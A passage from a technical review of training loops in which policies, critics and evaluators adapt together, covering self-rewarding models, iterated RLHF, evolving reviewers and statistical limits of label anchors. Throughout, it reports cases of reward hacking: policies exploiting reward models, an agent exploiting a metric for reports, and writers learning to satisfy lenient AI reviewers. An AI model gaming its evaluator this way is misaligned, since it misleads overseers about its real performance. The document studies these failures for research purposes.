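In ECHO, the critic that advises the policy adapts along with it, but the evaluator that defines success never changes. This makes the comparison with GRPO easier to interpret. However, a bias in the evaluator would distort the training of both the policy and the critic, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### One model that answers and judges

A separate reward model takes up a lot of memory and can fall behind as the policy improves. One model can instead both write answers and judge them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) began with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation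 (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

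The model's judgement improved without further examples of judging, but most of its skill came from the human data, which had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The answers also grew longer, which makes the win rate harder to interpret because GPT-4 decided the winners and AI judges often favour longer text. The researchers themselves also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. They did not study whether the loop encourages reward hacking. The loop was not fully closed, since a fixed model wrote the new prompts and another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round.

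*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of feedback and leads to reward hacking. It describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the same model also assesses its own judgements and trains on the results. This trains the judge, but the training signal still comes from the model itself.

A simplified case shows what can go wrong when no outside evidence enters the loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, and each round of preference training reaches its optimum, then

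$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the odds. An answer that starts with a probability of 60 percent, against 40 percent for the only alternative, rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent in three rounds, whether or not it is correct. A model that reads its answer and judges it explicitly can do better, because it may recognise mistakes that it still makes when writing. But if its judgement and its answers share a misconception, the loop strengthens it.

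### Keeping an outside signal

One way to limit this risk is to compute the policy's reward with a rule, as Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) do in *SPARK*. A program checks each answer against a reference, and GRPO trains the policy on the result. SPARK then reuses the attempts, which most training procedures discard, along with the program's results to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and correct a wrong one. This requires no human preference data, and Liu and colleagues estimate that training with a separate reward model takes about twice as much GPU capacity.

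During training, SPARK's judge can affect the policy only through the weights the two roles share, because it never sets the policy's reward. After training, the model also checks its own answers and tries again when it judges one to be wrong.

In the headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPARK averaged 58.8 on seven visual mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for GRPO, but only SPARK's figure includes these retries. GRPO with the same retries scored 56.6, so the comparable gain is 2.2 points. Retrying lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1 to 39.9 because the model often misjudged its own answers. Learning to judge therefore had some value, even if it had only a modest effect on the policy's training.

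Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, let the agent's own judgement into its reward, but only for part of training. In their method, Self-Guide, the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action and labels it positive, neutral or negative. These labels are worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

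where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the environment's reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, $r_t$ is the value of the label at step *t*, and λ sets how much the labels count.

These small labels can add up to more than the reward for success. In a simulated household where an episode may last 50 steps, an agent that fails but labels every step positive would receive 5.0 at full weight. An agent that also labels every step positive but succeeds in 15 steps would receive only 2.5, so GRPO would push the policy towards the failure. Wang and colleagues therefore keep λ at zero for the first 40 training steps, raise it to 1 over the next 10, and lower it again between steps 70 and 80.

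They tested this schedule on WebShop, a simulated online store, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO without self-assessment | 32.0% |
| Self-assessment guides actions but earns no reward | 49.2% |
| Self-assessment earns full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Reward phased in but not out | 53.2% |
| Reward phased in and out | 56.3% |

Most of the gain came from writing an assessment before acting, which does not change the reward. Rewarding the assessments added 7.1 points when this reward was phased in and out, but lowered performance by 9.5 points when it applied from the start. With a 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding the assessments added only 0.8 points beyond the gain from writing them.

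Wang and colleagues also tried teaching the small model to assess progress in advance, using examples from a much larger model, but training on the resulting self-assessments was unstable. They attribute this to the examples coming from fixed records, which did not match what the policy went on to do. Li and colleagues give the same reason for retraining the critic.

Whether a system has one model or two doesn't determine how much outside evidence it receives.

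| System | Source of the policy's reward | What trains the judge or critic | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | A separate reward model | Good and bad examples built from the policy's responses | A rule and reference answers |
| ECHO | A fixed evaluator | The improvement that follows each critique | The same evaluator |
| Self-Rewarding | The model's own scores | Human examples at first, then only the training of its answers | The initial human data |
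| SPARK | A rule | The rule's verdicts on the policy's attempts | Reference answers |
| Self-Guide | The environment and, for a time, the agent's own labels | The same reward as the policy | Success or failure in the environment |

### When shared weights pull in different directions

Even when the reward comes from a reliable source, sharing weights has a drawback, because an update that improves the model's judging also changes how it answers. Besides the tests-only run described earlier, Batjargal and Tomuro ran a version modelled on SPARK. Both runs kept the original weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct frozen and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights with 29.9 million parameters, about 1 percent of the total.

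In the tests-only run, GRPO updated the adapter based on the share of unit tests each program passed, with penalties for errors. The shared run did the same, then trained the same adapter on two further exercises. In the main one, the model saw a failing program and its error message and learned to write a correct program. The target was one of the model's own passing attempts, or the dataset's reference solution if it had none. In the other exercise, which had a twentieth of the weight, the model chose the better of two programs. Batjargal and Tomuro left out SPARK's exercise of judging a single answer because its one-word targets are so unlike a program.

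A server fault ended the tests-only run after five iterations, so the two runs can be compared only up to that point.

| | Before training | Tests only, iteration 5 | Shared adapter, iteration 5 | Shared adapter, iteration 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on training problems | not reported | 0.672 | 0.657 | 0.696 |
| HumanEval | 0.796 | 0.796 | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| Held-out problems from the training dataset | 0.634 | 0.636 | 0.628 | 0.632 |
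| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |

At the fifth iteration, the shared adapter had moved about 34 times as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, as the adapter in the tests-only run, and it scored lower on HumanEval. One iteration later it reached the highest training pass rate of either run, but its HumanEval score remained below the untrained model's. The average program length in each GRPO update fell from 185 tokens (word fragments) in the first iteration to 95 in the fifth and 86 in the sixth, compared with about 180 in the tests-only run. Program repair, the skill that the main exercise was meant to teach, did not improve. The original model repaired 4 of 34 failing programs, and the final one repaired 3 of 36.

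Batjargal and Tomuro call this single-adapter drift, meaning that the shared weights move away from the original model's way of writing code without the model getting better at new problems. Drift in this sense doesn't show how far the model has moved from what its designers want.

The difference on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164, from a single run of each method on one 3-billion-parameter model, so it may be due to chance. The difference in KL divergence is much larger and grew during training, even though the shared run had the stronger KL penalty, with a weight of 0.03 against 0.02. A shorter preliminary study, with three iterations on 200 problems, supports the idea that the extra exercises caused the divergence. Its KL divergence was 0.094 when the exercises had a high weight and the penalty was weak, 0.014 with a lower weight and a stronger penalty, and 0.001 with tests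 only.

It is less clear which feature of the exercises caused the change. In Batjargal and Tomuro's experiment, the shared run made more updates than the tests-only run. Some repair targets were reference solutions that the model had not written, so part of the change may come from imitating another style of code. Judging had very little weight, and unit tests supplied the policy's reward throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training one adapter for several tasks than about letting a policy and a judge influence each other.

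This may be why the result differs from those of SPARK and Self-Guide, which also train one model for both roles. Batjargal and Tomuro point out that in mathematics a solution and a judgement both consist of reasoning followed by an answer, whereas in their code experiment a solution was a whole program and a comparison was a single letter. They suggest giving each role its own adapter on top of the same original model. This would keep most of the memory saving, but they didn't know of any tests of this approach for code generation.

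The positive results have weaknesses too. SPARK's gain over GRPO is small once both can retry, and much of Self-Guide's gain comes from a change in how the agent acts. Cooper and ECHO provide stronger evidence that a reward model or critic should be updated along with the policy, because each was compared with a version in which that model was frozen. Both use separate models and a fixed outside signal.

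### What to keep from one round to the next

When human preferences are the only evidence, teams usually work in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and optimise the policy against it. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. In each round, the team must decide how much to carry over from the previous one. A team can also keep an evaluator fixed and replace it only at chosen checkpoints.

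*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the options over four rounds. As in the earlier work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large reward model replaced the human labellers and defined the true score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being trained had 70 million. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, which makes the comparisons more dependable than most in this area.

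They first varied whether the reward model trained on only the newest comparisons, a sample from every round, or all the comparisons so far. Using all of them worked best. With a single round, the true score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance under all three options. Training on all the comparisons takes more compute each time, but sampling the same number of comparisons each round did not work as well.

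Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models worked little better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, combining their scores did better and came close to the results of pooling the data.

The choice of starting policy mattered more. Restarting each round from the original model, as it was before any reinforcement learning, was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to prolonged optimisation, which had left the policy's outputs with too little variety. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

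A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit of retraining in stages, they assumed that each stage would continue training the policy from the previous one, which is the arrangement that failed here.

Restarting doesn't break the co-adaptation, because each new policy still supplies comparisons for the next reward model. What lasts is the growing set of comparisons, while the policy's bad habits disappear with its weights. The price is that each round discards the optimisation already done, which limits how far the policy can improve. (Training a fresh policy on the final reward model is also useful as a test for drift.)

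Even in the best configuration, most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues' simulated labeller applied the same standard throughout, whereas human labellers get tired, disagree, and can be persuaded by wrong answers. If the policy learns to produce such persuasive wrong answers, the next reward model will learn the same mistake from new comparisons, and restarting the policy won't remove it.

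## Replacing an evaluator in stages against fixed labels

Iterated RLHF replaces the reward model after every round, whether or not the new one is better. A more cautious design keeps the evaluator fixed for a period called an epoch while it compares possible replacements in the background. At the end of each epoch, it switches only if a replacement does better than the current evaluator on the anchor, a set of labels that the loop can't change.

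*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search built on this principle. Like earlier Gödel machines, the search rewrites an agent's code and favours the versions that score well, but the earlier systems kept the same evaluator throughout. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from edits to the harness, including the prompts and code that turn the model into an evaluator.

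### How the search works

The search builds an archive of workspaces, each descended from an earlier one. A workspace contains a task agent (such as a coder), an evaluator (such as a code reviewer), and a meta-agent that can edit both.

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores every task agent until the end of the epoch.
2. At each step, the system either expands the archive or tests a workspace already in it. To expand, it picks a workspace whose descendants have done well, and the meta-agent edits a copy. To test, it runs one more task and records success or failure.
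3. The edited workspaces contain new versions of the evaluator. These challengers judge items from the anchor, and the system counts how often they match the labels.
4. At the end of the epoch, the system compares the challengers with the current evaluator. The one with the best score on the anchor takes over, and a tie keeps the current one.
5. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every result that depended on the old one, and a new epoch begins.

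The comparison in step 4 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which Iacob and colleagues call best belief. If an evaluator has matched *S* labels and missed *F*, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. This keeps a challenger from winning on a short lucky streak. A challenger that got five out of five items right scores 0.61, while one that got 80 out of 100 right scores 0.73.

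The labelled data come in three parts. The meta-agent can see results on the first part while it edits. The second part, the validation set, determines which workspaces the search favours and which evaluator takes over. The third stays unused until the search ends.

### What a replacement can lose

Let *Q*(*e*) be the exact score of evaluator *e* on the whole anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of the exact score. If the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then

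$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \max_{e} Q(e) - 2\eta \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta$$

The estimate for the new evaluator may be up to η too high, and the estimate for a better rival may be up to η too low, so the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than that rival. If all the estimates are accurate to within 3 points, for example, it can be at most 6 points worse.

This bound applies to accuracy on the anchor's own items. It also applies to new items of the same kind if η includes the error from having a limited number of labels, which can make η much larger.

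### Why the old scores have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 45 of writer A's 50 papers. A stricter reviewer then takes over and accepts 2 of A's next 10 papers and 5 of 10 from a newer writer, B. If the system keeps the old results, A's acceptance rate is 47 out of 60, or 78 percent, and A still ranks above B. Without them, A's rate is 20 percent and B's is 50 percent, so B ranks higher. Keeping the old results would mean that the search is still guided partly by a standard that has been replaced.

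Each result is stored with a list of the evaluators that affected it, so replacing an evaluator erases only the results it affected. Results from software tests, for example, survive a change of reviewer. The papers and patches also stay, and the new evaluator scores them only if the search returns to their workspace. Because each epoch is about twice as long as the last, the total number of rescorings is at most twice the number of evaluations, or about 25,000 in a search of 12,288 evaluations. Rescoring everything after every evaluation could take 75 million.

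In a control run without erasure, the ranking of workspaces barely moved when the reviewer changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. It is less clear whether erasure produced a better reviewer. Accuracy on the anchor was 95.0 percent with erasure and 92.9 percent without it, but both figures have margins of error of more than 10 points.

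The evidence for replacing the reviewer at all is stronger. In the same experiments, a reviewer that never changed was 78.2 percent accurate, with a margin of 4.4 points. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor.

### Results on code

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. A code reviewer judged each patch alongside the usual tests. The held-out set had only 28 tasks. The best coder passed 23 of them (82.1 percent), compared with 21 (75.0 percent) for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. At high reasoning effort, the counts were 24 and 23.

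Even this small gain is hard to credit to better reviewing. The reviewer's anchor had 114 patches, half of which passed the tests, and most of the others came close. The system replaced the reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, and the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.22. Yet every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80 percent of the failing patches that the search produced. Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search "almost no signal".

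The last reviewer, which came after the winning coder, was better at telling passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19 percent of the failing patches, compared with 85 percent for the earlier reviewer. But it also accepted only 47 percent of the passing patches, compared with 89 percent.

Attempts to improve the reviewer may have directly helped the coder, which could explain the coder's lead, since 83 percent of the accepted code edits changed code used by both or changed both roles. The two-task difference may also be due to chance. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the new system passed 119 of 166 held-out tasks against 116, with 26 to 42 percent fewer search tokens. These results are stronger evidence that the search uses fewer tokens than that the coder is much better.

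### Papers, and a reviewer that favoured AI writing

Scientific papers have no equivalent of a test suite, so the anchor was a set of 100 papers with known accept or reject decisions. The reviewer that did best on this set scored the writer. To compare the final writers, Iacob and colleagues had each one produce 100 papers and gave them to four AI reviewers. The table shows the percentage that each reviewer accepted.

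| Writer | Hand-written reviewer prompt | Reviewer from an earlier system | Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-evaluator search | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 | 21.8 |
| Red Queen, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 | 38.8 |
| Red Queen, best found | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 | 40.5 |

The Red Queen reviewer came from the same search as the Red Queen writers, so it isn't an independent judge. Without its scores, the averages are 25.7, 42.0 and 43.7 percent, and most of the advantage remains. But no humans reviewed the papers, so the result shows only that the writers became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, which may share the same weaknesses.

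One such weakness was already visible. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues used an adversarial pool. Whenever the system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The replacement score became

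$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{+} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_{-} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_P$$

where $p_{+}$ is the reviewer's accuracy on papers that humans accepted, $p_{-}$ is its accuracy on those they rejected, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool that it rejects. Under this formula, rejecting the whole pool instead of none of it is worth as much as judging half of the good human papers correctly.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on 100 held-out human papers was 80 percent, compared with 84 percent for the reviewer it replaced and 88 percent for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. Since half of those papers had originally been accepted, these figures imply that the new reviewer accepted 31 of the 50 good papers and 1 of the 50 bad ones. The reviewer it replaced had accepted 38 and 4, so the new one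 was harsher on good human papers too.

Nobody had labelled the AI-written papers as good or bad. Equal acceptance rates would show fair treatment only if the two groups were equally good. With equal rates, the reviewer is still too lenient towards the AI-written papers if they were worse, and too strict if they were better.

The pool also strengthens the case for calling this co-adaptation, because papers that fooled one reviewer help to select the next. Without the pool, the choice of reviewer depends only on the anchor labels. The writer can still affect the reviewer indirectly, since they share code and the search favours workspaces in which both do well. The published ablations switch off the pool and the replacements, but none freezes the writer while the reviewer evolves, which is also needed to test for co-adaptation.

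An experiment on mathematical proofs shows why an evaluator from the same loop as an agent shouldn't be used to score that agent in the final comparison. Three graders gave the best Red Queen prover an average of 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-built system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor would let evaluators drift, and that a good one keeps them close to the distinctions already in its labels. In a separate account of the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, such as the adversarial pool, to help evaluators go beyond those labels.

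### Designs with less outside evidence

Expert labels are expensive, and some tasks have none. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels the loop needs to ten. Its system, Double Ratchet, builds a metric by combining small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. It favours metrics that agree with the ten reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. It then audits the metric against a second set of labels that the loop never reads.

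On code, database queries and written reports, agents improved 88 to 110 percent as much as they did when the same method used true answers or the best available rubric. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the metric no longer detected anything useful.

Ten labels are few enough to match by luck. If each label were yes or no, a metric that answered at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search over a thousand such metrics would more likely than not find one that did. The method therefore relies heavily on its other restrictions. These didn't stop the agent from learning to exploit the metric for written reports. An independent judge flagged the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to those from before training in 77 percent of the pairs where it had a preference.

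*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) updates its grader and solver without labels. Another agent revises the grader's instructions in one round and the solver's in the next, using the solver's attempts and the grader's critiques. By default, DUET then uses a labelled validation set to choose which versions to keep and when to stop, so labels can affect the result even though they never enter an update. However, it performed about as well with a fixed number of rounds and no such selection.

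*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses no reference labels during training, and compares two rules for accepting a new evaluator. One part of the system answers questions, and another writes the rubric for marking the answers. Both are text instructions to the same frozen model. DecoEvo accepts a new rubric writer if it improves on either of two audits without doing much worse on the other. The first audit checks for requirements that the rubrics omit. The second takes pairs of answers with nearly equal scores, asks the model which is better before giving it the rubric, and checks whether the new rubric distinguishes them.

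The alternative rule accepts a new rubric writer if the current answers score higher under its rubrics. These are the official scores, averaged over five runs, with GPT-4o on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

| Method | Official score |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 40.9 |
| Answers improve, rubric writer fixed | 41.7 |
| Both change, and audits decide on the rubric writer | 45.3 |
| Both change, and the answers' score decides on the rubric writer | 40.3 |

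Under the last rule, the official score peaked and then fell, while the system's own score finished at 89.1. Across three models and five benchmarks, this rule did worse than a fixed rubric writer in 13 of 15 cases. The two co-adapting versions started from the same instructions and used about the same amount of compute, so the acceptance rule probably caused the difference. A loop that keeps evaluators because they give the agent higher marks selects for lenient evaluators.

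*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by giving the system no benchmark scores or reference answers. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator uses tools to inspect the result, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet. The agent and evaluator can then change their instructions and try again, for three rounds of two attempts each. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if a fixed reviewer prefers its reports, regardless of which evaluator's reports it reads first. The agent's new instructions stay only if the evaluator selects an attempt made with them.

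On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, Lin and colleagues report these averages from three runs.

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Red Queen method adapted to run without labels | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator fixed | 35.4% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% |
| A different search, given benchmark scores | 42.6% |

Letting the evaluator change added 1.6 points, which is only about one standard error with three runs of each version. Gains of 2.4 and 1.3 points on two other benchmarks make a real effect more plausible. Another experiment isolates the evaluator more cleanly by giving the initial and evolved evaluators the same six attempts at each task. The initial evaluator chose a passing attempt in 31.2 percent of tasks, and the evolved evaluator did so in 35.8 percent.

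The method in the last row used benchmark scores both as feedback during the search and to choose its final answer, so it could pick out a correct attempt whenever it had made one. The remaining gap of 5.6 points therefore includes mistakes in choosing as well as in learning. In one finance task, for example, the evaluator in Verify by Doing mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a wrong answer. The agent, evaluator and reviewer all run on the same model, and Lin and colleagues warn that all three may share such errors. The system resets after each task, so its results don't show whether an evaluator without labels would stay reliable over a longer period.

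| System | What determines whether a new evaluator stays | Reference labels behind that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Accuracy on the anchor, sometimes with an adversarial pool | About 100 |
| Double Ratchet | Agreement with reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs | 10, plus a separate audit set |
| DUET | An update agent revises it, and validation selects a version | A validation set |
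| DecoEvo | Two audits by the same model | None |
| Verify by Doing | A fixed AI reviewer | None |

### How much an anchor can tell

An anchor is a sample, so its verdicts are partly luck. If an evaluator is right 80 percent of the time and judges *n* labelled items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 100 labels, this is 4 points, so the 4-point difference between the adversarial reviewer and its predecessor on 100 test papers could easily be chance.

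Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose 50 challengers are all 80 percent accurate and their errors are independent. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner appears about 89 percent accurate, 9 points better than it is. The table gives the average exaggeration, in points, for other cases.

| Labels | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 200 |
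|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 400 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the exaggeration, while quadrupling the number of challengers raises it by only about a fifth. Challengers descended from the same evaluator also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration. If their measured scores have a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 9 points to 6.4. Fifty challengers is realistic, since the DeepSWE archive contained 82 workspaces.

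Best belief doesn't remove this exaggeration. It penalises an evaluator that has judged few items, but if every challenger has judged the same 100 items, it ranks them in the same order as their raw accuracy.

With 100 labels, the selection bound is also weak if the aim is accuracy on new items. For all 50 estimates to be within η of the truth with 95 percent probability, η has to be about 13 points. The bound then allows a loss of up to 26 points, although a loss that large is very unlikely.

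### How repeated selection wears out an anchor

If the current evaluator and its 50 challengers are all equally good, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so a challenger wins 50 times out of 51, ignoring ties. The system almost always reports progress when there is none. At the next checkpoint, 50 new challengers are compared with a winner that was chosen by luck, and one of them beats it about half the time. At the third checkpoint, the chance is about a third. The winning score keeps rising and replacements become rarer, just as they would if the search were finding better evaluators and starting to converge.

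The incumbent's lucky score then keeps better evaluators from replacing it. If the incumbent's true accuracy is 80 percent but it scored 89 percent on the anchor, a challenger with a true accuracy of 85 percent has only about a one in ten chance of beating that score. By this stage, using the anchor to choose evaluators means promoting some for no good reason and rejecting better ones.

Hiding the labels slows this process but doesn't stop it. The Red Queen meta-agent never sees the validation results, but they still influence which workspaces it edits. An evaluator whose quirks happen to suit those 100 items has more descendants, and they inherit the quirks. DecoEvo therefore treats data used repeatedly to accept or reject changes as part of the selection process, and reports final results only on separate data.

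*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how much damage this can do when a system accepts changes to an agent's prompt. Under the usual rule, the system kept any change that raised the score on the same 40 problems. In runs where no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them brought no gain on 120 fresh problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points. The models were small and the changes were to prompts, but using this rule to accept a new evaluator would create the same problem.

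PACE replaces that rule with a betting test that uses only items where exactly one of the two versions is right. The candidate starts with a stake of 1, which grows by 50 percent each time the candidate is right and halves each time it is wrong. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the system checks.

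That limit applies to each candidate separately, so 50 useless candidates could still produce 2.5 false acceptances on average. Requiring a stake of 1,000 would keep the chance of any false acceptance among the 50 below 5 percent, but a candidate would need 18 straight wins, and two good evaluators may not disagree 18 times on a small anchor. The guarantee also assumes that the same items didn't shape the candidate. ZayxShawn relies on experiments, not proof, to show what happens over a whole run.

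The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits how much information a search for a new evaluator can get from the fixed labels. It uses two labelled sets, one open to the search and one sealed. To score an evaluator, the procedure compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the two figures roughly agree, it returns the open-set accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the sealed set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the sealed-set accuracy with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the sealed set needs replacing.

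In a search for evaluators, this method would expose a challenger that had only memorised the open labels, and the sealed labels could be queried many more times before they stopped being a reliable test. However, the method doesn't make a small sample more precise. With 100 sealed labels, the threshold has to be larger than the ordinary fluctuation of about 4 points, so the method would miss small amounts of overfitting.

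Checking an evaluator against fixed labels also doesn't show whether the labeled examples still resemble the agent's work. The DeepSWE reviewers improved on their fixed set of patches while accepting most of the failing patches the coder was producing. To detect this, a team has to label some of the agent's latest outputs and check the evaluator on those as well.

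## Changing tasks and environments as the agent learns

An agent can outgrow its tasks, just as it can outgrow its evaluator. When trained with GRPO, it learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. To keep tasks useful, designers add a process that measures the agent's performance and uses the results to choose, write or edit its next tasks. This process needs its own goal, which largely determines what kind of tasks the agent gets.

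### Tests that evolve against programs

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted a network that could sort any list of 16 numbers in as few comparisons as possible. The best network known at the time used 60.

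Hillis let a large population of sorting networks reproduce according to how well they sorted sample lists, and the best network needed 65 comparisons. He then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population was a small set of lists, which reproduced according to how many of its lists the network paired with it failed to sort. Sets that most networks could sort died out, and harder ones spread. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons.

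The tests' only goal was to make networks fail. This was safe because it is possible to sort any list, so a failure was always the network's fault. A computer can also check whether a list is in order, so no test could come with a wrong answer. Tasks for language-model agents often lack one or both of these properties. (Even without these problems, two populations can go round in circles or stop putting useful pressure on each other.)

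### Aiming for a success rate

Suppose a generator builds mazes and earns a reward whenever the agent fails to get out. Its surest strategy is to wall off the exit, but then the agent fails every attempt and learns nothing.

The simplest remedy is to reward the generator for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, do this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One is the agent. The other, the simulator, writes tasks along with a way to check the answers. If the agent solves *k* of the *n* tasks in a batch, the simulator's reward is

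$$R = \exp\left(-\beta(\hat p - \alpha)^2\right), \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \quad \alpha = 0.5$$

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from 50 percent. The table uses β = 10 as an illustration.

| Agent's success rate | Variance of the outcome, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that four attempts include both a success and a failure | Simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
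| 10% | 0.09 | 34% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 88% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 34% | 0.20 |

Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is roughly proportional to this variance, which is highest at a 50 percent success rate. The formula therefore gives the same reward for a task the agent has barely begun to learn as for one it has nearly mastered.

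GenEnv then discards every batch with a success rate more than 10 percentage points from the target and trains the simulator on its own past tasks from the remaining batches, giving more weight to batches with higher rewards. These batches have success rates between 40 and 60 percent, so with β = 10 their rewards range only from 0.90 to 1.00, and the largest training weight is only 10 percent above the smallest. Unless β is much larger, the cut-off affects what the simulator learns more than the reward formula does.

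Measuring success over a whole batch also leaves a loophole. If half the tasks in a batch are trivial and half are impossible, the batch has a success rate of 50 percent and earns the full reward, although no task in it would teach the agent anything. Measuring each task's success rate over several attempts would close this loophole.

The trained agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model. It gained 40.3 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, but only 2.3 points on travel planning. Much of this improvement could come from having more training data, so Guo and colleagues also ran a version in which the simulator wrote new tasks throughout but never learned from the agent's results. The full system scored 12.3 percent higher than that version on a validation set of tool-use tasks. The full system's score on that set was 0.458.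 An agent trained on a fixed collection of tasks written by a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.438, even though the collection was about 3.3 times the size of the original training set.

During training, the agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks rose from 14 percent to between 40 and 60 percent and mostly stayed there. The average length of its answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks were becoming harder, although a longer answer doesn't always mean a harder task.

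### Rewarding regret

A success rate can't distinguish a task that the agent is starting to learn from one that depends on luck. An agent that has to guess coin tosses will succeed half the time and never improve. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, reward the generator for regret instead:

$$\text{Regret}(\text{task}) = U(\text{best possible agent}) - U(\text{current agent})$$
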